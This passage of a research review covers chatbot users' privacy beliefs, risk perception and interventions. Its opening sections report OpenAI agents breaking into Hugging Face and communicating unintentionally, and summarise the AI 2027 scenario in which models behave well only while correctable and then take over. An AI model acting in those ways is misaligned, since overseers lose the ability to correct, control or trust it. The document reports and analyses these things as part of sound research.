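The incident is much weaker evidence of risk in asking a chatbot for a recipe, and it had nothing to do with what users had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI did report that unintended communication between its agents rose sharply during training, which partly supports the idea that training can make AI harder to control. But that training rewarded agents for completing tasks, and the problem didn't come from storing more of people's data.

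### Whether control will last

Experts disagree about whether people could lose control permanently, and how soon. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects this to become possible within a few years. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which a company uses AI to do its AI research. Each generation of models helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. Staff can no longer check most of the work themselves, so they rely on AI to supervise AI. If the models have learned goals that differ from what their developers intended, they may behave well only as long as people can still correct them. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps up its pace and AI takes over, while in the other the company slows down and regains control.

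*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

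These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. People would lose control only if they also failed to steer such systems and then failed to stop them. The forecasts matter because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to do either. If AI made research five times as fast, a year of progress would take about ten weeks, and by the time anyone solved a safety problem that now takes a year, the models it was solved for could be several generations out of date.

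Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think ordinary institutions can keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people let it do in the world. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to take a long time to adopt AI too. An intelligent system isn't automatically powerful, because people decide which accounts, machines and decisions to entrust to it. Companies also have reasons to be careful. Uber and Cruise left the self-driving car business after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

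Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with the methods that already keep unreliable people and machines from doing too much damage, such as limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. This approach doesn't rely on developers to produce a perfectly obedient model. They expect AI to do more of the work over time and people to spend more of their time supervising it.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the danger could arise inside an AI company, long before any hospital or bank has adopted the technology. Slow adoption by a health service would not slow a laboratory that uses AI to build more AI. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument, because the agents caused harm without any customer having to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that isolation and monitoring are ordinary security measures, and that OpenAI carried them out badly. That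 seems fair, but their case also depends on companies taking such precautions before something goes wrong, and OpenAI is one of the companies with the most money and expertise to do so.

Political disagreements could also make AI harder to control, even if people agree that control is needed. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage. In a Fox News poll, US voters were almost evenly divided over whether the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI.

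The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both wrote that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that AI shouldn't be in charge of critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They mainly disagree about whether it will arrive soon. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are near-term enough that the end of 2027 should show whether they were roughly right.

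## How these beliefs shape perceived risk and behaviour

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied why people fear some technologies more than others. Their work helps explain what chatbot users worry about and why many of them do little about it.

### Dread, trade-offs and resignation

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked experts and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year, while lay people's followed it only loosely. Two of the lay groups rated nuclear power the riskiest, but the experts rated it much lower. The experts saw more risk than lay people did in X-rays, which also involve radiation.

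People saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, and those of X-rays as more voluntary and familiar. The researchers found that two underlying dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for nine ratings of this kind. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made these dimensions well known.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both dimensions again, but for half of the hazards it covered, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third. Someone may therefore feel unable to control what a company does with their chats but not dread it.

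If the theory carries over to AI, the belief that nobody understands it should make it seem less familiar, and the belief that nobody controls it should make it more frightening. Training AI on users' chats is harder to classify because it is new and invisible but not deadly.

Privacy researchers more often start from a trade-off called the privacy calculus, in which people share information when the benefit seems to outweigh the risk. In its simplest form:

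share if benefit > probability of harm × severity of harm

A mistaken belief can distort any of these estimates. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought the coding assistant Copilot was safer than ChatGPT because "that's offline". Copilot's model ran in the cloud, so she underestimated the probability of a leak.

People may also take no precautions because they think none would help. Nine of the 19 interviewees justified sharing personal details by saying that social media, government databases or schools already had them. Malki and colleagues warn against mistaking this resignation for indifference. One participant in their UK survey wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

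Users who are resigned and users who have weighed the drawbacks may both leave the privacy settings alone, but they should react differently to a control that is easy to use and seems to work. When Zhang and colleagues told people about ChatGPT's training opt-out, many wanted to use it, including some who weren't worried about what they had shared. This suggests that they hadn't given up on privacy, though telling an interviewer they would use a setting is easier than finding it.

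### What worries people most

Malki and colleagues showed participants ten scenarios. For each one, people said whether they had heard of it and whether they thought it was possible, then rated their concern on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack leaks chats, names and email addresses | 52% | 63% |
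| Predictions from budgeting chats affect a user's credit score | 20% | 59% |
| Advertisers buy insights from chats about an illness | 39% | 52% |
| A chatbot manipulates a user into sharing bank details | 21% | 52% |
| A browser extension leaks a user's messages | 25% | 45% |
| An attacker makes a chatbot reveal other users' data | 27% | 42% |
| Information stays in a model after the original is deleted | 52% | 30% |
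| The authorities use chats as evidence | 46% | 29% |
| Company staff read chats | 40% | 25% |
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |

About 74% of people were only slightly concerned about training or not concerned at all. Unfamiliarity may partly explain why some scenarios worried people more than others. Training was the best-known scenario and the least worrying, while few people had heard of financial profiling or deception, and many found them alarming. But unfamiliarity can't explain why twice as many people worried about a cyberattack as about information staying in a model, because those two scenarios were equally well known.

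The wording probably matters more. The cyberattack scenario ends with people's names on the internet and the financial one with damage to a credit score, whereas the training scenario ends with better AI models and no mention of harm. Yet 42% worried about an attacker getting a chatbot to reveal other users' data, and some people may not have realised that training on chats can make this possible.

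Participants also worried less about staff or the police reading chats than about companies reusing them for advertising or credit scores. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, call this kind of harm "secondary use", a legal term for collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. The survey came out in 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, so people might rate the advertising scenario differently today.

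Participants were most often "very concerned" about deception (33%), even though fewer of them thought it possible than any other scenario. In Malki and colleagues' data, 64% thought a chatbot could do this, which contradicts the paper's statement that participants "overwhelmingly did not believe" it could.

It is reasonable to worry more about a breach than about training. A breach can expose whole conversations along with users' names, while a model rarely reproduces something that appeared only once in its training data. But few participants can have based their ratings on this reasoning, since many misunderstood what happens to their data after training.

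### Why memorisation seems abstract

Only three of Zhang and colleagues' 19 interviewees mentioned memorisation before the interviewers did. They included P17, who had seen Copilot complete a classmate's ID number, and P2, who was worried about her short stories. When the interviewers explained the risk to the other 16, four were surprised and became more worried, and three of those four thought they might change what they share. The other 12 remained unconcerned.

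Many of the 12 participants thought they hadn't shared anything sensitive. P6 assumed the model would separate her identity from whatever it memorised. P3 had told ChatGPT a false weight, so she didn't mind if it leaked. P8 thought other people couldn't tell whether a leaked detail about her was true.

Others found the risk hard to imagine. P1 and P10 believed the company uses messages only to judge the quality of the chatbot's replies. On this view, a message may affect how the chatbot responds to other users, but it won't be repeated to them.

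In the published interviews, six of the ten people who thought that messages become training data either raised memorisation themselves or became more worried when they heard about it. Only one of the eight who thought of messages as a quality signal did so. The comparison is rough, but technical knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because half of each group had a technical background.

This is only weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the belief made no difference. The same researchers also classified the beliefs and the reactions from the same conversations.

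The interviews are also old. In 2023, P8 said she hadn't seen any news about such leaks. Since then, researchers have recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from commercial models, and a German court has ruled on song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. People who have read about these cases may find memorisation easier to picture, though a model that can reproduce a novel won't necessarily reproduce a private message.

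### What people do to protect themselves

Fifteen of the 19 interviewees said they changed what they typed to protect their privacy. P4 and P18 removed personal details from emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, then put the details back. P3 named a different college in the same university system when asking for career advice. P10's employer didn't let her share its data, so she described how a dataset was organised instead of pasting it in. P17 split his unpublished paper into small pieces.

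Five people avoided some tasks altogether. P19 wanted financial advice but wasn't comfortable revealing his family's income or how many children he had. He asked in general terms, got a less useful answer and gave up.

These are people's own accounts, and they may remember being careful better than being careless. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched what people did. In spring 2025, they had ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as searching a housing contract or drafting an email. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the researchers didn't tell the students the study was about privacy.

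Eight students shared most of this information and showed no sign of having considered protecting it. Another left out the senders and recipients of some emails but didn't keep this up in later tasks. The tenth barely used the chatbot. All ten were studying computer science, so a lack of technical education is unlikely to be the main reason most of them didn't protect the information.

In a second session, a panel interrupted any message that contained certain personal details and offered to remove them, replace them with invented ones or make them vaguer. Eight of the ten students now disguised at least some of the details. But only one looked for details the panel hadn't flagged. Four others noticed or suspected that there were some, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them.

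The documents were invented, so the students had less to lose than with their own data. The panel always came in the second session, so some students may have become more careful for other reasons. Even so, the students thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how their beliefs influenced particular decisions.

Most participants considered whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. P9 kept the names in a car contract so the chatbot could tell people apart, but immediately removed his social security number. P5 copied an insurance document starting just below his name and said, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." This is risky because the rest of a document can also identify a person.

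P4 opted out of training, turned off memory and then stopped disguising details. He reasoned that the company would "lose a lot of money if they actually train on it". With the real ChatGPT, he would probably have been right about training, but OpenAI would still have stored the conversation. He also asked the chatbot to replace the names in a set of emails to protect people's identities, which meant sending it the original names.

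### Confiding in a chatbot

People who use a chatbot for emotional support can hardly avoid sensitive subjects. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT in this way at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025).

Ten of the 21 participants took precautions, mostly by leaving out or disguising personal details. P15, who was between 65 and 74, asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then talked about the woman as if she were someone else. This made it easier for P15 to discuss her own problems, although anyone who read the chat could still learn a good deal about her.

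The other 11 took no precautions, for reasons that often overlapped. Seven recognised that sharing could harm them but cared more about immediate relief, which is broadly consistent with the privacy calculus. Five were resigned, including P9, who said, "I can't stop it anyway." Five also hoped that their data would do some good. P14 partly hoped that AI would train on her chats, because she didn't want others to suffer as she had.

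P14 and the short-story writer in the 2023 interviews both believed that a company could train on their messages, but the belief encouraged one to share and the other to hold back. What people share depends on whether they want a company to use their data this way, as well as on whether they believe it can.

Seven of the 21 participants thought that HIPAA (the US law on the privacy of health records) or similar rules protected their conversations. P7 thought a chatbot that could draw on research should also be able to draw on laws such as HIPAA. P21 assumed she had accepted such terms when she clicked to agree. In fact, HIPAA covers certain healthcare organisations and the businesses that handle data for them, and most chatbot services are neither.

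People can confide in a chatbot either because it seems human or because it doesn't. Kwesi and colleagues think that people confuse a chatbot's human-like empathy with human accountability, which fits someone who expects a chatbot to keep secrets as a therapist would. One participant, P16, instead felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her.

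The researchers use the term "intangible vulnerability" for a tendency to see emotional disclosures as personal but not as something others could exploit. P12, who had talked to his chatbot about his weight, worried about hackers mainly if they could get a credit card number or information about his children. The British survey shows a similar pattern. Even when the information was relevant to their task, 93% of participants were not at all willing to share banking details, compared with 21% for health and medical history.

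Being careful with card numbers makes sense because a stolen one can cost someone money within minutes, although a medical history, unlike a card, can't be replaced. People may also find it easier to picture a thief with their card number than an insurer with a record of their anxiety. In the mental health interviews, people who feared hackers often left out identifying details, whereas those who feared employers or insurers had more general worries and seldom acted on them.

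### Too much caution, too little, or the wrong reason

The table pairs some of these beliefs and several from earlier sections with what people do because of them. The last column is a judgement about typical cases, because whether someone is too cautious also depends on what they have to lose.

| Belief | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot learns from each message at once | Refuse to try one | Too much caution, since training happens later and many services offer an opt-out |
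| The model might repeat a paper that it receives whole | Paste in a few sentences at a time | Too much effort for little protection, since the company still stores the pieces |
| Health privacy law covers chatbots | Confide freely | Too little caution |
| A text without a name is anonymous | Remove the name and leave the rest | Too little caution, since other details can identify the writer |
| Opting out of training removes the risk | Stop disguising details | Too little caution, since the company still stores the chats |
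| Other people's messages would spoil a personal model | Refuse to share an account | Right action for the wrong reason, since sharing it would expose the chat history |
| A chatbot forgets everything when a chat ends | Open a new chat after a bad answer | Usually the right action, though saved memories can carry over |
| Every message goes straight into a model that strangers use | Leave out card numbers | Right action for the wrong reason, since the stored chat is the more certain risk |

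People can also be too relaxed because they trust a chatbot's parent company, or because they think opting out removes what a model has already learned.

None of the studies used for the table changed people's beliefs to test whether their behaviour changed too. The evidence that beliefs shape behaviour comes mostly from people's own explanations, and behaviour could instead shape beliefs. For example, someone who relies on a chatbot every evening has a reason to believe something reassuring about where the conversations go. Kwesi and colleagues found that people who held themselves responsible for their data took more precautions than those who left it to companies or the government, but people who already take precautions may come to see privacy as their own responsibility.

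Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief. P10, a participant in the 2023 interviews, pasted only parts of her résumé into ChatGPT. She said this was because there were too many words to select and she was "kind of lazy", but her behaviour could be mistaken for a precaution.

### Whether fear of losing control crowds out other worries

Some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms it already causes. If so, believing that AI is beyond human control could make people less alert to those harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024.

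The experiments randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

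The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third and largest experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so.

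One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and so many tests can easily produce a few false alarms:

expected false positives if no effect is real = 69 × 5% ≈ 3.5

After a correction for multiple tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

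This is much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the interviews provide, but it covers only people's reactions just after reading a few headlines. Years of alarming news could have a different effect. Newspapers and parliaments also have limited time, so they might neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that the long-term debate "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

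Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. The team includes campaigners, who have a practical interest in finding a message that works, but the team's argument fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely.

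Both studies also came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Readers may now react differently to headlines about AI escaping control, because those headlines can describe a real event.

Of the immediate harms, people in the experiments worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi didn't examine whether the headlines changed what people were willing to type into a chatbot. Greater concern might not have changed that much. Most of the British participants were seriously worried about a data breach, yet on average they had taken only 1.4 of the eight privacy precautions in the survey.

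## What changes people's beliefs

Mistaken beliefs about chatbots may lead people to take the wrong precautions, so researchers have tried to explain chatbots better through videos, articles, lessons and warnings. These often shift people's opinions of AI a little but change their behaviour less. The clearest changes come from practice or from help that appears while someone is typing.

### Describing AI differently

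*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without AI expertise to watch one of three short videos or none. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video suggested everyday uses, and the companion video presented language models as possible social partners. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

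The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video gave the most accurate account of how a model works, but it didn't lower the ratings compared with no video. It made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15, compared with 4.70 without a video) and more positive about the technology. Overall, people who watched a video were surer of their ratings, even though the videos gave them very different ideas.

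The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 new participants, and the companion video had a similar effect. This time participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned.

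People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself, when people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. In this test, contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so the extra caution wouldn't by itself have led to more correct answers, although a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer outside the laboratory.

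Hou and colleagues tested whether wording alone changes people's beliefs. In the first half of 2026, 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. Half of the versions described the systems in human terms, and the rest avoided such terms. For example, one article mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

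The researchers compared the groups with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results would be 10 times as probable if the effect existed as if it didn't. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control. There was weak evidence that wording affected whether people expected AI to match human teachers.

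Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of that shift. The result on loss of control was inconclusive even for these articles.

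The two experiments can be reconciled because they tested different things. The companion video made claims about what AI can be to people, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the words. Their results suggest that removing words such as "thinks" from one article does little to change readers' views of AI, though the researchers note that years of exposure to such language could have a larger effect.

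### Testing a chatbot can increase trust

In one study, people who looked for a chatbot's faults rated it as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations and often failed to find the problems they expected. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report a problem.

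An average of about two conversations each is a very weak test. If a chatbot gave a bad answer in half of all conversations, one person in four would still see nothing wrong in two:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

This doesn't explain why trust also rose among people who did find problems. The researchers think participants judged the chatbot largely by how useful it was and took its answers to be deliberate and reasoned. The University of Maryland's article about the study, *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, adds that a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of sources reassured people. Users tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for a crime, and could easily miss subtler bias.

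### Lessons and warning labels

A two-hour workshop had a clearer effect on behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who attended the workshop with 40 who didn't. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging answers and improving their requests. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out important information.

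Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions without changing them, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was right, and their final answers scored modestly higher.

The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, which would make it look more effective than it was if those pupils were less motivated. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, and the study can't separate their effects. Pupils' ratings of their familiarity with AI and trust in it didn't reliably predict what they did, so a questionnaire would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

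A 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru found that a short AI literacy lesson didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations of an AI's recommendations didn't reduce over-reliance by themselves. It also reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when researchers described the AI as having values. An accurate technical explanation doesn't necessarily change behaviour the most.

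Warning labels take less time than lessons, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The researchers instructed a chatbot to take the user's side and had 2,610 people talk to it about a real personal conflict. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners throughout the chat.

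The table shows how each group differed from people who saw no label, in standard deviations. A difference of −0.18 means the average person in the group scored lower than about 57% of people who saw no label.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
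| It may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Only the drops in trust after the second and third banners were statistically significant. A small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations remains possible in the other columns, but people who had read that the chatbot might flatter them were still influenced by its flattery to much the same extent. People can enjoy hearing that they were right without believing that a chatbot is human, or even objective.

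The longest gap between an intervention and a test in these experiments was two days, at the French school. The second video experiment repeated the effect with new people but did not show that it lasted in the original ones. People who used Theta's answers after watching the companion video rated models' intellectual capacities lower than people who had only watched the video, a sign that the effect can fade quickly.

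### Warnings before people share something

Another problem with privacy lessons is that people must remember them while busy with something else. Nezhad and colleagues showed ten computer science students a warning panel as the students tried to send a message, and eight disguised at least some personal details. The panel also had shortcuts to two ChatGPT settings, the training opt-out and the memory switch.

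In the first session, without the panel, none of the ten students looked for either setting, although both were in the usual menu. With the panel, eight explored the settings and five used at least one. This is good evidence that the students' earlier inaction was partly due to inattention, since they are unlikely to have learned much about language models in the one to four days between sessions.

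The shortcuts didn't give the students all the information they needed. Two students turned memory off, but one wasn't sure whether the chatbot would still remember earlier messages in the same chat, and the other hadn't expected it to forget them. P1 opted out of training but doubted that this would fully protect anything private. P3 said "I would opt out of this" but left training on after reading the setting's description, which was consistent with ChatGPT's own.

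The study doesn't show what would happen if the panel disappeared again. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) offers a little evidence. It also had students use a privacy tool inside a simulated chatbot. Before using the tool, two students mentioned opting out of training as a way to protect themselves, and afterwards only one did. These numbers are too small to show that learning failed, but they give no sign that it succeeded. Most of the students wanted a tool like this in their chatbots.

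People don't always want a warning where it would help them. All 21 participants in the hotel-booking study by Wang and colleagues thought that Gemini needed privacy notices, but six thought that ChatGPT didn't, because it hadn't asked them for sensitive information. None of the 21 had pictured OpenAI as a separate recipient of their data. A simple diagram of where a message goes might correct that, but neither their study nor these experiments tested one.

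### Settings that are hard to find or understand

Even people who understand that a chatbot may train on their conversations have to find out how to stop it. When Zhang and colleagues examined ChatGPT in August 2023, training was on by default. Users could opt out with a switch in the settings, but this also turned off their chat history. They could keep their history by opting out through a form instead, but the link to it was in a help article.

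Fourteen of the 19 interviewees hadn't known they could opt out at all. During the interviews, 18 found the switch, but nobody found the form without help. Several people didn't want to lose their history, including P17, who understood fairly well how the model works. P8 said giving up her data felt "like something mandatory". Researchers call designs that steer people away from a choice they might prefer "dark patterns".

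OpenAI later replaced the form with a privacy request website. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, reports that OpenAI separated the history and training settings in April 2024. That removed the main drawback of opting out in ChatGPT, though training is still on by default and Gemini still links the two settings.

The name of ChatGPT's training setting has also changed. A user quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complained that the name used to include chat history and model training but was now only "improve the model for everyone". Online guides still used the old name. The new name is accurate but incomplete, and someone who wants to stop a company from training on their chats could easily overlook it.

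But a clearer name might put people off the product. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined how different controls affected people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 0.31 times as high with a training opt-out as with controls for deleting data. For example, if half of the people offered deletion gave a certain rating or higher, about 24% of those offered the opt-out would do so. The most common concern about the opt-out was confusion about how training works. Local processing, which can keep conversations away from the company altogether, was the least popular control. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give people a reassuring delete button and say little about training.

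AI products also have many privacy settings. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, October 2026) found 788 documented controls in 30 AI products, about 26 per product. The companies stated the default for only 40% of them. Only six products had a documented way to opt out of human review. In the other 24, a user who knows that employees may read a chat can do little except leave out what they don't want read. The researchers examined companies' documentation, not whether the controls worked, and may have missed some that appear only after login.

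So better explanations are not enough, but defaults don't account for everything either. In Malki and colleagues' British survey, only about a quarter of the people who knew they could opt out of having their data used for training had done so, and some of the others probably didn't mind. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different defaults, which would show how much of the inaction is due to the design rather than indifference.

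A product can also protect people who have never thought about what happens to their data. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration in which a patient asks about a blood pressure reading. The conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and an advertising platform unless privacy preferences are set. The patient gets the same answer either way. The protection was incomplete in another of their demonstrations, where websites that received the user's preference stopped recording the visit but the company running the AI still kept its own log.

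### An explanation short enough to remember

Zhang and Magerko (2025), in *Generative AI Literacy*, reviewed 100 sources and drew up 12 guidelines for what users should learn. One of them describes the context as a short-term memory, which helps to explain why a chatbot loses track of a long conversation. But it also tells users that a chatbot doesn't retain context automatically, which is misleading for a product with a memory feature and doesn't mention the company's records. A short explanation could cover all three:

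> A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, using patterns from its training and the text in front of it, which may include web pages, your files and notes about you. It doesn't learn while you chat. But the company usually keeps what you type, and its staff may read it or use it to train a later model.

Someone who remembered this explanation would know that a fluent answer isn't a stored record, and that a link doesn't guarantee that the sentence above it is accurate. They wouldn't waste weeks trying to train a chatbot by talking to it, or assume that starting a new chat erases everything. They would also have a reason to hesitate before sharing a confidential document, even after opting out of training, because the explanation treats keeping a chat and training on it as separate.

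The explanation would not correct other mistakes. A person could still remove their name from a letter but overlook other details that identify them, or expect deletion to remove what a model has already learned. The explanation also doesn't cover which famous texts a model can recite, which other companies receive a copy, what an agent might do with access to an email account, or whether people can understand or control AI.

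Nobody has tested this wording. The machine video made a similar point about prediction but barely changed how much people relied on an AI's answers, so people would probably need practice as well as the first sentence, as in the French workshop. The last sentence would be most useful next to the upload button.
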